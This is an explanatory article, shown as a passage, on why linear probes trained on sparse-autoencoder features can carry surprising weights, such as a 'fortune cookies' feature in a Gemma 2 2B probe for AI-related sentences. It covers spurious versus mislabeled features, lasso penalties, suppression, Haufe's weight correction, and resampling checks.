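# Debugging a probe through its surprising feature weights: is the correlation spurious, or is the feature's description wrong?

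## Probes, features and their written descriptions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict a property of a text, such as whether it is about politics or makes a harmful request. Researchers can fit a probe to the activations directly. They can also pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of components called features, and fit the probe to those. Public catalogues attach a short written description to each feature, so a person can read a probe on features as a list of descriptions, each with a weight showing how strongly the feature counts for or against the property. Some people debug their probes by looking for entries that make no sense, since these may point to a fault in the probe.

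A surprising weight may equally point to a fault in the feature's description. An experimenter trained a probe of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to tell sentences about AI and computers from other sentences. Several of the features with the largest weights were predictable, such as software architecture and server operations. But another was described as "terms related to fortune cookies and superstitions associated with them". Its weight was negative, so the more active the feature was, the less the probe counted a text as being about AI. Most topics other than AI are also evidence that a text isn't about AI, so it is odd that this one should matter more than nearly all of some 16,000 other features. The probe may be exploiting an accidental pattern in the training sentences, or the feature may have little to do with fortune cookies and the description may be wrong,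 and the weight alone can't show which.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a row of numbers called the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, the row has a little over two thousand numbers. Any information about the text that later layers use must be present in the activations in some form, so it makes sense to look there for properties of the text.

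A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. A high total means yes. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) defines a linear probe more generally as a linear model fitted on a representation that a deep network generates. To train a probe, a researcher collects texts for which the right answers (the target classes) are already known, runs the language model on them, and uses a standard method such as logistic regression to find weights that separate the two groups. This leaves the language model unchanged. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 such datasets and mostly used the activation at the last token of each text. Their targets ranged from whether a headline ran on the front page to whether a named athlete plays basketball.

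### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer row of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that longer row back into something close to the original activation. Each position in the longer row is a feature, and the number there shows how strongly the feature is active. The decoder holds one fixed row of numbers for each feature, as long as the activation itself, and this is the feature's decoder direction. In symbols:

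x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, d₁ is the decoder direction of the first feature, and f₁ is how strongly that feature is active. Only a few of the f's are nonzero for any one token, so the sum has few nonzero terms even when the autoencoder has many thousands of features.

Take a toy model whose activations have just three numbers, and suppose that on some token the activation is (3.1, 5.1, 1.6). The encoder gives 5 for feature A, 2 for feature B and zero for everything else. A's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), B's is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the offset is zero. Then:

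5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 4.0, 0) + (0, 1.2, 1.6) = (3.0, 5.2, 1.6)

The reconstruction misses the true activation by (0.1, −0.1, 0). Real autoencoders also leave a remainder, which a probe on features cannot access, and this remainder can contain useful information. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal research note from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a classifier on the remainder alone and found that it did about as well as one trained on the features. They suggested that the autoencoder underestimates how active its features are and so leaves traces of them in the remainder, but they did not investigate the cause further.

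The fortune-cookie feature comes from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The collection has over 30 million features in total, and the smallest autoencoders have about 16,400 each. Training minimizes the sum of the squared reconstruction error and a penalty proportional to the number of active features. Every decoder direction has length one, so a feature's strength is given entirely by its f. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definitions for the newer Gemma 3 models.

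Neither of those two quantities measures whether a person can understand a feature. If a language model represents many concepts but only a few at a time, as researchers hope, then directions that match concepts would be the most efficient way to rebuild its activations. Features often do seem to match concepts, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* web page describes a feature as a detector for a specific concept. In their paper, Lieberum and colleagues more carefully call the learned units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts hypothesized to make up the model's own representations. But "feature" is generally used to mean the learned unit, whether or not any concept corresponds to it.

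The toy model also shows why a probe on raw activations is so hard to read. The second number in the reconstruction, 5.2, gets 4.0 from feature A and 1.2 from feature B, so a probe weight on that number applies to a mixture of both. In a real model, each number mixes a great many features, so nobody can describe it in a word. A weight on feature A applies only to A, and if A has a description, we can read the description alongside the weight.

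Kantamneni and colleagues learned something about a raw-activation probe by running it over millions of tokens of ordinary text and looking at the tokens that scored highest. Bricken and colleagues therefore go a bit too far when they conclude that classifiers on features are interpretable and classifiers on raw activations are not. But the highest-scoring tokens gave only one overall picture of the probe, whereas a list of features splits it into parts that one can examine separately.

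### Where the descriptions come from

A feature gets its label after the autoencoder is trained. Someone runs the autoencoder over a large body of text, picks out passages on which the feature is strongly active, and asks a language model for a short phrase that covers what they have in common. The label is therefore a guess from a sample. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls it a hypothesis about how the feature behaves, and classes a label as weakly supported if the only evidence for it is selected activating examples. Labels can differ in scope even when a feature is easy to describe. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one feature from a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, active on about one token in 700, has three labels from three different language models: "terms related to luck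 and fortune", "luck, auspicious events, or superstitions", and "luck and superstition". All three mention luck, but the first leaves out superstition. Someone who saw only one of these labels in a probe's list of features would not know that its scope was open to question.

### AUC and distribution shift

Much of this literature uses the AUC, short for "area under the curve", to measure how well a probe separates two classes. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two texts about AI get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two texts about other things get 0.5 and 0.1. The AI text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUC does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no. It also works for a single feature, since one can fit a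 probe that uses only that feature.

The AUC depends on the test texts. An easy way to get them is to hold back part of the dataset before training, but that part will be much like the training data. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) explains that if the dataset contains an accidental pattern, both parts contain it, and a classifier that relies on the pattern will score well. The fault stays hidden until someone runs the probe on texts from another source.

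A distribution shift is a difference between the texts a probe is trained on and the texts it is later applied to. Researchers can create one deliberately. Kantamneni and colleagues used eight shifted test sets. For some, they translated the prompts into another language, and for others they changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

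A feature can become much worse at a task when the input distribution shifts. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on the same prompts in French.

### Spurious features and mis-explained features

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found very few who held to that definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it carries over to new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it harms anyone. One of their examples shows why the causal definition is awkward for a classifier. The range of the tide has no effect on how bright the night will be, but it still predicts the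 brightness because the phase of the moon drives both.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) counts a feature as spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. For probes on text, this test rejects too many features. A text can be about AI without mentioning servers, but a mention of servers is still good evidence that it is about AI. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a spurious correlation as one that holds during development but not in deployment, which suits debugging better. Applied to probes, this definition makes a feature spurious if it predicts the target class in the training data through a link that fails where the probe is meant to be used.

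Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the probe is for. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons, and often found that it gave a large negative weight to a feature active on academic formatting instructions, such as word counts and italic headers. Those instructions did go with harmless requests in the synthetic training data, but a harmful request elsewhere could include them too. Bricken and colleagues note that the correlation was true of that data and spurious only for a classifier that has to generalise.

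The same feature can be spurious for one probe and valid for another. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the classes in three news datasets with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because it tracks the length of the text. A probe that relies on length to predict an article's subject will fail when given longer or shorter articles. The feature also scored 1.000 on a dataset with "isshort" in its name, where length seems to be what the probe has to predict. Kantamneni and colleagues classify all four results as spurious, but the last one is not spurious if the dataset is what its name suggests.

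Probes pick up shortcuts partly for a reason unrelated to language. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* studies the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, and finds that it favors directions along which the data vary a lot. If an irrelevant difference between texts is large, the classifier gives it weight. Rescaling the data so that they vary equally in every direction reduces the problem.

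However, a feature that fails under a distribution shift is not necessarily spurious. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated "living room" into 15 languages, their feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one, so it provided no evidence about the French phrase, misleading or otherwise. They treat this failure to activate as a separate explanation from spurious correlation, and based on their shifted tests, they think it accounts for more of the loss.

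A feature is mis-explained when its label does not match what activates it. Kantamneni and colleagues used a dataset of place names to test which features could identify places in Italy. The best single feature reached an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They concluded that the feature responds to Italian things and that the label is incorrect. A milder mismatch occurs when a label is correct but incomplete. The living-room feature's label describes mentions of living rooms and parlours but omits that the mentions have to be in English.

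The probe doesn't use labels, so correcting the Italian feature's label changes none of the probe's scores. A spurious feature harms the probe even if its label is accurate. One feature can have both faults, and Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in a dataset of human writing and ChatGPT text. The feature told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82. Its label was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", which would be a strange way to tell people from machines, and the label was wrong, since the feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. When they looked at the last token of each text, they found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, a quirk of the dataset that isn't evidence of who wrote a text. The feature would have been just as surprising with a correct label, but that label would have directed attention to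 the punctuation.

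## How the weighted list is made and what a weight means

The fortune-cookie probe comes from Zuiderveld's post *Making Linear Probes Interpretable* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. Zuiderveld trained the probe on features because earlier probes on raw activations had given directions that worked but hadn't shown why. Zuiderveld also used the weights to build a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its output.

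### From sentence pairs to a ranked list

Zuiderveld began with 64 pairs of sentences (128 in total) that are similar in form but differ in topic. For example, "Neural networks learn patterns from data" is paired with "Students learn patterns from textbooks", and "Large language models generate text" with "Authors write novels by hand". Words that both sentences share can't help the probe much, so it has to rely on the differences. The choice of negative sentences, the second in each pair, also determines what a negative weight means. Zuiderveld's describe people and traditional or mechanical processes, so a feature with a negative weight is evidence for those topics, but not necessarily for others such as cookery or football.

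Zuiderveld ran each sentence through Gemma 2 2B, took the activation at the last token in layer 16, and passed it through the sparse autoencoder. The next step cut the roughly 16,000 features down to the 2,000 with the highest F-scores. The F-score comes from a standard statistical method called analysis of variance, and it compares the distance between two class averages with the spread inside each class. For two classes of n sentences each:

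F = n × (m⁺ − m⁻)² / (2s²)

Here m⁺ is the feature's average activation on the positive sentences, m⁻ is its average on the negative ones, and s² is its variance within a class. If the averages are 3 and 1, s is 4 and n is 64, then F is 64 × 4 / 32 = 8. Features with no real link to the topic have an F of about 1 on average.

Kantamneni and colleagues used a simpler filter, ranking features by the absolute difference between the class averages. They kept 16 features when they wanted a probe that was easy to read and 128 when they wanted more accuracy. Their filter favors features with large activations, whereas the F-score doesn't depend on a feature's scale.

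Both filters use the right answers, so it matters which sentences they are run on. If someone computes the F-scores on all the sentences and only then sets some aside for validation, those sentences have already influenced which features were chosen, and the validation accuracy will be too high. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, avoided this in a study of leukaemia patients by repeating their filter within each training set. Zuiderveld doesn't say which sentences were used to compute the F-scores.

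### The L1 and L2 penalties

With 2,000 features and about a hundred training sentences, a great many sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly. A penalty on the weights gives the fit a way to choose among them. Zuiderveld used the elastic net, a method that Zou and Hastie proposed, which minimizes

sum of (target − score)² + λ₁ × sum of |w| + λ₂ × sum of w²

The target is a number that stands for the class, such as 1 for AI and 0 for anything else. The second and third terms are the L1 and L2 penalties, and the two λ's control their strength.

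The L1 penalty makes the list short enough to read by removing every feature whose weight would have been small, while the L2 penalty shrinks weights without removing any features. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and a fit without penalties would give one feature a weight of 3 and another 0.8. An L1 penalty alone subtracts λ₁/2 from the size of every weight and stops at zero, so with λ₁ = 2 the weights become 2 and 0. An L2 penalty alone divides every weight by 1 + λ₂, so with λ₂ = 1 they become 1.5 and 0.4.

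Zuiderveld chose the mix of penalties by five-fold cross-validation, which fits the probe on four fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been the test set. The best mix was L1 alone, so the probe that Zuiderveld describes as an elastic net is a pure L1 fit, or lasso. Kantamneni and colleagues also used an L1 penalty for their probes on features.

### Last token or maximum

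A text has many tokens, but the probe takes one number per feature for the whole text. If a feature's activations on the five tokens of a sentence are 0, 3, 0, 7 and 0, a last-token probe uses 0 and a probe with maximum pooling uses 7.

Zuiderveld's example sentences have no full stop, so their last tokens belong to words such as "data", "textbooks" and "hand". A feature that is active on "novels" but not on "hand" doesn't affect the probe's score for "Authors write novels by hand". Finding out how the fortune-cookie feature got its weight therefore requires looking at its activations on final words. These can still depend on the rest of the sentence because the model has processed all of it by then, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues chose the last token.

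In the Anthropic research note, Bricken and colleagues used maximum pooling, which detects a feature wherever it is active but discards the location. Longer texts also give each feature more chances to reach a high value, so pooled activations tend to rise with length, and a probe may learn length by accident.

Maximum pooling can make a probe on features more accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues found that last-token probes on features beat their best probes on raw activations in 2.2% of datasets, while pooled probes on features did so in 19.6% of the 60 datasets they tried. This comparison was partly unfair because the raw-activation probes still used only the last token. When the raw-activation probes used every token too, the 19.6% fell to 8.7%.

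### The fortune-cookie report

Zuiderveld's fit left 82 features with non-zero weights, 48 positive and 34 negative. These are the ten largest by absolute size, with the labels shortened:

| Rank | Feature | Weight | Label, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10996 | +0.0474 | innovation and new technology |
| 2 | 1085 | +0.0261 | software architecture |
| 3 | 16147 | +0.0222 | programming or running servers |
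| 4 | 879 | +0.0213 | code for language processing |
| 5 | 10168 | −0.0213 | "Blas" and "laser" |
| 6 | 1466 | +0.0194 | loading and saving models in code |
| 7 | 10376 | +0.0176 | object detection and monitoring |
| 8 | 11485 | −0.0155 | fortune cookies and related superstitions |
| 9 | 4432 | −0.0155 | relationships and complex emotions |
| 10 | 9474 | +0.0144 | laws and legal concepts |

The list has other odd entries besides the fortune-cookie feature. "Blas" and "laser" rank above it, and legal concepts, trains (rank 19) and drug metabolism (rank 20) also count in favor of AI. The feature labelled "references to artificial intelligence and its applications" ranks only twelfth, with a weight of +0.0129. At the bottom of the list, fifteen features have weights smaller than 0.001, and the last prints as +0.0000.

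The positive weights add up to 0.3616 and the negative ones to −0.1639, so the total absolute weight is 0.5255. The fortune-cookie feature has 0.0155 of this, or about 3%, which is well above the 1.2% average for 82 features but still a small part of the probe.

Zuiderveld reports 100% accuracy on the training sentences and 88.5% on the validation sentences, with a precision of 91.7% and a recall of 84.6%. Precision is the share of sentences the probe labels positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positive sentences that it labels positive. Zuiderveld gives no counts, but one can infer them. If a fifth of the 128 sentences were set aside, a common choice, there were 26 for validation and 102 for training. If 13 of the 26 were about AI, and the probe labeled 11 of those and one other sentence positive, then precision is 11/12, recall is 11/13 and accuracy is 23/26, which all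 match the published figures.

On this reading, one sentence changes the accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. The probe clearly learned something, because guessing would get 23 or more out of 26 right only about once in 23,000 tries. But the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 71% to 96%, and a validation set this small can't show whether any one small weight is useful.

Some of the weights also seem to fit noise. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that when an L1 fit with squared error has a unique solution, it has at most as many non-zero weights as training examples. Here the limit would be about 102, and the probe kept 82. With 2,000 features to choose from, a fit could probably sort 102 sentences perfectly even with randomly assigned classes, so the perfect training score is weak evidence that the probe learned a real difference between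 the classes. The drop to 88.5% on new sentences suggests that part of what it learned applies only to the training set.

### Scores, contributions and units

In symbols, the probe's score for a text is:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here b is the constant, x₁ is the activation of the first feature and w₁ is its weight. The product w₁x₁ is the feature's contribution to that text's score. If the fortune-cookie feature has an activation of 20 on some text, it contributes −0.0155 × 20 = −0.31, and it contributes nothing when it is inactive. Activations in these autoencoders are never negative, so a feature with a negative weight can only lower a score. A feature with a large weight may be inactive on nearly every text and so almost never affect the answer.

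To see how much a feature does across a whole dataset, one can average the scores within each class and subtract. The constant cancels, which leaves

(mean score of positives) − (mean score of negatives) = sum of wⱼ × (mⱼ⁺ − mⱼ⁻)

where mⱼ⁺ and mⱼ⁻ are the feature's average activations in the two classes. This is exact for any linear probe, and it divides the separation between the classes into one part per feature. Suppose the fortune-cookie feature averages 2 on the AI sentences and 6 on the others. Its part is −0.0155 × (2 − 6) = +0.062, so it helps to pull the classes apart. If the averages were the other way round, its part would be −0.062 and it would push the classes together. A feature can have a large weight and still add nothing to the separation, if its average is the same in both classes.

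The size of a weight also depends on the units of the feature. If someone multiplies all of a feature's activations by 10, a fit without penalties will divide its weight by 10, and every contribution stays the same. With a penalty, the change of units can change the probe. The feature now needs only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution, so its L1 penalty is smaller and it is more likely to keep a nonzero weight.

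A common remedy is to standardize the features first, dividing each by its standard deviation so that they all vary equally. Zou and Hastie assume standardized features, but Zuiderveld doesn't mention standardizing. The autoencoder's decoder directions all have length one, which gives the activations a common unit, but some features typically reach much higher values than others. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.02 and typical activations around 50, and another has a weight of 0.05 and typical activations around 4. The first ranks lower on the list but adds about 1.0 to the score when it is active, compared with about 0.2 for the second.

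### Suppression

Zuiderveld summed up the probe as technology and code minus emotions and superstitions. This summary treats each weight as an association, so that a negative weight means the feature is more active on the negative sentences. That interpretation can be wrong even with unlimited data, accurate labels and a perfect fit.

Suppose y is the target class, 1 for a text about AI and 0 for any other. Let s be a matter of style, 1 for formal writing and 0 for informal. Both are independent coin flips, so style provides no information about topic. There are two features. The first responds to both topic and style, and the second only to style:

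x₁ = y + s
x₂ = s

There are four equally likely kinds of text:

| y | s | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When x₁ equals 1, the text could be informal writing about AI or formal writing about something else, so x₁ alone has an AUC of only 0.875. x₂ alone has an AUC of 0.5. But x₁ − x₂ equals y in every row, so a probe with weights of +1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂ classifies every row correctly.

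On a ranked list of this probe's weights, formal writing would have a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as any other. It gets this weight by cancelling the part of x₁ that is unrelated to the topic, which is called suppression. A reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that formal texts in the training data tend not to be about AI. In the formula for the class gap, the average of x₂ is 0.5 both for texts about AI and for the rest, while the average of x₁ is 1.5 for texts about AI and 0.5 for the rest. The whole gap of 1 therefore comes from x₁, but removing x₂ would still make the probe worse.

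An L1 penalty makes suppression less common. Let the fit minimize half the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. For small λ, the best weights are

w₁ = 1 − 8λ
w₂ = −1 + 12λ

As λ increases, the suppressor's weight shrinks faster than the first feature's. At λ = 0.05 the weights are 0.6 for the first feature and −0.4 for the suppressor. The suppressor drops out at λ = 1/12, while the first feature remains until λ reaches 1/4. A filter that scores each feature separately also tends to remove suppressors, since x₂ has the same average in both classes. Kantamneni and colleagues' filter, which keeps 16 or 128 features, would rarely keep one. Zuiderveld's filter could easily keep one, because it keeps 2,000 of about 16,000 features, and many of the 16,000 are probably inactive on all 128 sentences.

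### Haufe and colleagues' correction

The same problem arises in brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on signals from many sensors and use the weights to see where in the brain an activity takes place. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why this can go wrong. In one of its examples, which has the same structure as the one above, one sensor picks up a brain signal and a heartbeat, another picks up only the heartbeat, and the best classifier subtracts the second sensor's signal from the first's.

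The misleading weight can also be positive, and even the larger of the two. In another of their examples, the first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the target class, and the second has one of only 0.04, which is due to chance. Because the two sensors' noise is correlated, the best classifier uses both and reaches 0.92, giving the second sensor a positive weight twice as large as the first sensor's.

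Haufe and colleagues distinguish forward models from backward models. A forward model describes how the signal of interest produces the measurements, and its numbers show where that signal is present. A backward model, such as a probe, computes the signal from the measurements. Its weights have to both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and one can't tell from a weight which it is doing. One can read the weights directly only if the features are uncorrelated.

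Their correction turns a backward model into a forward one. For a probe with a single score, it replaces each weight with

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, score) / Var(score)

which measures how much the feature tends to rise when the score rises. In the style example the score equals y, so the corrected values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Haufe and colleagues show that for ordinary least squares one can use the target class in place of the score. The covariance of a feature with a two-valued target is proportional to its class gap, mⱼ⁺ − mⱼ⁻, so the simplest version of the correction is to print each feature's two class averages next to its weight.

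They tested the correction on simulated data with 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the measurements, a distracting signal 60%, and noise the rest. Before the correction, the weights' correlation with the signal's true pattern was 0.44 for logistic regression without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. After the correction, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three. A shorter list of weights is therefore not necessarily more accurate. The L1 fit dropped many sensors but still put large weights on a corner of the grid where there was no signal.

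For the fortune-cookie feature, the check would need only its activations on the 128 sentences. If its average activation is lower on the AI sentences, the negative weight agrees with the plain association. If the average is about the same for both classes, or higher on the AI sentences, the weight must come from the feature's relation to other features or from noise. Zuiderveld's report lists weights and labels but no class averages, so we can't tell from it which case applies.

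The correction doesn't separate spurious associations from sound ones, because both appear as a difference between the class averages in the training data. The correction also depends on how well the probe works. If the score contains leftover noise, features that correlate with the noise will get corrected values above zero.

### Correlated features

Sparse autoencoders often have several features that are active on much the same text. Zou and Hastie write that the lasso tends to keep only one of a group of highly correlated features, chosen arbitrarily. Suppose two features have identical activations and the fit needs a total weight of 0.04 between them. The L1 penalty is the same for 0.04 and 0, for 0.03 and 0.01, or for any other split without opposite signs. An L2 penalty spreads the weight evenly, because the sum of the squared weights is smallest when both are 0.02. Zou and Hastie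 added an L2 term partly for this reason, but cross-validation removed it from Zuiderveld's probe, so the probe's penalty doesn't favor an even split.

Tibshirani gives an example with five observations and ten variables in which two algorithms found different, equally good solutions to the same L1 problem. One gave the fourth variable a weight of 0.497, and the other gave it zero. He proves that such ties essentially never occur when the variables are continuous. But feature activations are mostly zeros, and two features that are active only on the same single training sentence are exactly proportional. Standardizing them makes them identical. Tibshirani also proves that no two solutions of the same L1 problem can give a variable opposite signs, so a tie can remove the fortune-cookie entry from the list but can't make its weight positive.

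Near-ties matter more in practice than exact ties. If two features are almost identical, the solution may be unique, but replacing a few sentences can change which one stays on the list. In one of Zou and Hastie's simulations, there were 15 useful variables, in three groups of five near-copies, and 25 useless ones. The lasso typically kept 11 variables and the elastic net 16. So a feature missing from an L1 list may be as closely linked to the target class as one on it. The fortune-cookie feature could be on the list in place of a near-copy with a less surprising label.

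### Refitting on resampled and shuffled data

The simplest way to find out which weights depend on the particular sentences is to fit the probe many times on slightly different data. For each round, one draws 64 pairs at random from the original 64 with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and about a third don't appear at all. Each round has to repeat every step, including the F-score filter, because the filter might select different features. After 200 rounds, one counts how often each feature made the list and with which sign. If the fortune-cookie feature has a negative weight in 190 rounds, that weight doesn't depend on a handful of sentences, but if the feature makes the list in only 60, its place there was partly luck.

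The counts can also show when two features substitute for each other. If one survives in 120 rounds and the other in most of the remaining 80, but they seldom appear together, they probably give the probe the same information. It then makes more sense to interpret their combined contribution than either weight alone.

A stable weight can still be misleading. In Haufe and colleagues' simulations, the weights on the empty corner of the grid were highly stable across repetitions and would have passed a significance test. Suppression is a real property of the data, so resampling doesn't remove it.

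Shuffling the target classes instead estimates how large the weights would be if the features had no link to the topic. For each pair, a coin flip decides which sentence counts as the one about AI, and the probe is then fitted again. The activations and the correlations between them stay the same, but any link to the target class is now due to chance. The penalty should stay at its original strength, because choosing it again by cross-validation would often give one heavy enough to remove every feature, leaving no weights to compare.

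The fortune-cookie feature attracted attention because it came eighth on the list, so its weight should be compared with the eighth-largest weight in each shuffled fit, whichever feature that is. If that weight is 0.0155 or more in 300 out of 1,000 shuffles, an eighth-place weight of this size is not unusual. If this happens in only 5, noise is an unlikely explanation. But the weight could still come from an accident in how Zuiderveld wrote the sentences. If the negative sentences happened to end more often in words that activate the feature, the weight would hold up under resampling and stand out from the shuffled fits just as a sound one would.

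## What can lie behind a surprising weight

When a weight looks wrong, we need to find out whether the feature's label is right and whether the feature's link to the target class will hold where the probe will be used. Any combination of answers is possible, so there are four cases. The examples in this table come from Kantamneni and colleagues, and one of them is less certain than it looks.

| | The link holds in use | The link fails in use |
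|---|---|---|
| The label is right | An odd but sensible cue: text-messaging terms as a sign of spam | A shortcut (suspected): strings of numbers as a sign that a headline dates from Obama's presidency |
| The label is wrong | A sound cue with the wrong name: Italian things, labelled as names of researchers | Both faults: the length of a text, labelled as mathematical notation |

Only the right-hand column contains faults in the probe. Chance, suppression, and mistakes in the dataset's target classes can also produce a surprising weight, but they don't fit into the grid.

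### The four combinations

Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. For each dataset, they fitted a separate probe to each of the 128 features that passed their filter, then had GPT-4o label the feature whose probe did best. Most of these top features were either relevant to the task or visibly spurious. The paper lists 16 of the most interesting, so we can't tell from the list how common each combination is.

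The best feature for recognizing spam had an AUC of 0.907 and the label "keywords and phrases related to text messaging and SMS communications". The label is probably right and the cue makes sense, even though every message in the dataset is a text message. Spammers often ask the reader to text a number, while people seldom mention texting when they text a friend. The feature would be much less useful for spam emails, so it is sound only if the probe will be used on text messages.

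Feature 50817 recognizes places in Italy but has a label about researchers' names. A short calculation supports Kantamneni and colleagues' conclusion that the label is wrong. When the feature is inactive on two texts, the probe gives both the same score, which counts as half a win in the AUC. If the feature is active on a share p of the Italian places and on no others, its AUC is at most

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

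Activity on places outside Italy can't raise this limit. To reach its AUC of 0.989, the feature must be active on about 98% of the Italian places, and very few of those can be names of researchers. The calculation doesn't show what the feature responds to. It could be Italian-looking spelling, which would identify most Italian places but not the German-speaking towns in the north. Still, a place name is so short that it can contain few accidental cues.

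Feature 10555, labeled "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations or identifiers", had an AUC of 0.782 for headlines from the Obama years, and Kantamneni and colleagues list it as potentially spurious. By the same formula, a feature with that AUC must be active on at least 56% of the headlines in one of the two classes. But the probe uses only the last token, and few headlines end in a number. So this label is probably wrong too, or much too narrow, and we can't tell whether the feature's correlation with a headline's date is spurious without knowing what the feature responds to.

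Another feature listed as potentially spurious is active on questions, particularly those beginning with "Why?", and it identifies questions about causality with an AUC of 0.947. This cue seems sound, since "why" questions usually ask about causes. It would fail only on causal questions that are worded differently.

Feature 106376 has both a spurious correlation and a wrong description. Its label is "sections of text related to mathematical or programming notation and expressions", but it seems to track text length in three news datasets. The datasets come from AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, and the feature's AUC is about 0.99 on each. A single number such as length can rank one category above all the others and another below them, but a third would fall in between. If the negatives in each dataset were an even mix of the other three categories, the third AUC could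 be no higher than about 0.67. The positives and negatives therefore probably differ in length because of how someone selected or cut the articles, not because of the news itself.

Labels about numbers or notation are particularly suspect. Four of the 16 features have such a label, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced two of those features to text length and punctuation instead.

### Chance, suppression and wrong target classes

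Chance and suppression are unlikely to explain the high scores in that list, because each probe used a single feature and was scored on held-out texts. Chance or suppression can produce a surprising weight in a probe with dozens of features and little training data.

Suppose half of a probe's 128 training sentences are about AI, and a feature unrelated to that topic is active on only three of the 128. The probability that all three fall in the same class is about a quarter. With 400 such features, around 100 will be active in only one class and so look like evidence for it. This chance difference should disappear in new sentences written in the same way. A difference caused by a shortcut would remain, because the new sentences would contain the same accidental pattern.

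A suppressor's weight, unlike one due to chance, should keep its sign when someone refits the probe on new data. The suppressor should also correlate with at least one other feature on the list, the one whose unwanted variation it cancels.

Mistakes in the target classes matter most when they follow a pattern. If a share e of the target classes in a balanced dataset are wrong at random, the gap between a feature's class averages shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size, so 10% wrong leaves 80% of the gap. Random mistakes therefore make a feature look weaker, but they don't tend to reverse the gap unless more than half the classes are wrong.

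Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern can reverse the sign of a feature's weight. Suppose a probe is trained to detect texts about AI, but whoever labeled the dataset thought of AI as chatbots and put most articles about self-driving cars in the non-AI class. A feature for self-driving cars would get a negative weight, even though its description is accurate and the probe reproduces the dataset's answers correctly. To notice the problem, someone has to read the texts that activate the feature and disagree with their assigned classes, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

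Each cause should leave a different combination of traces:

| Cause | Texts that activate the feature | Class averages in training | New texts from the same source | Texts from actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but sensible cue | Match the label | Differ | Differ | Differ |
| Sound cue, wrong label | Don't match | Differ | Differ | Differ |
| Shortcut | Match | Differ | Differ | Same or reversed |
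| Both faults | Don't match | Differ | Differ | Same or reversed |
| Chance | Either | Differ, often because of a few texts | About the same | About the same |
| Suppression | Either | About the same | About the same | Usually about the same |
| Wrong target classes | Either, but some are in the wrong class | Differ | Differ if the same people sort them | Shrink or reverse once someone sorts them correctly |

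The last column is the hardest to fill in, because it requires texts from actual use with reliable target classes. Sometimes even those aren't enough, because people act on a model's predictions and so change the outcomes it predicts.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong in a medical project of the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of their methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

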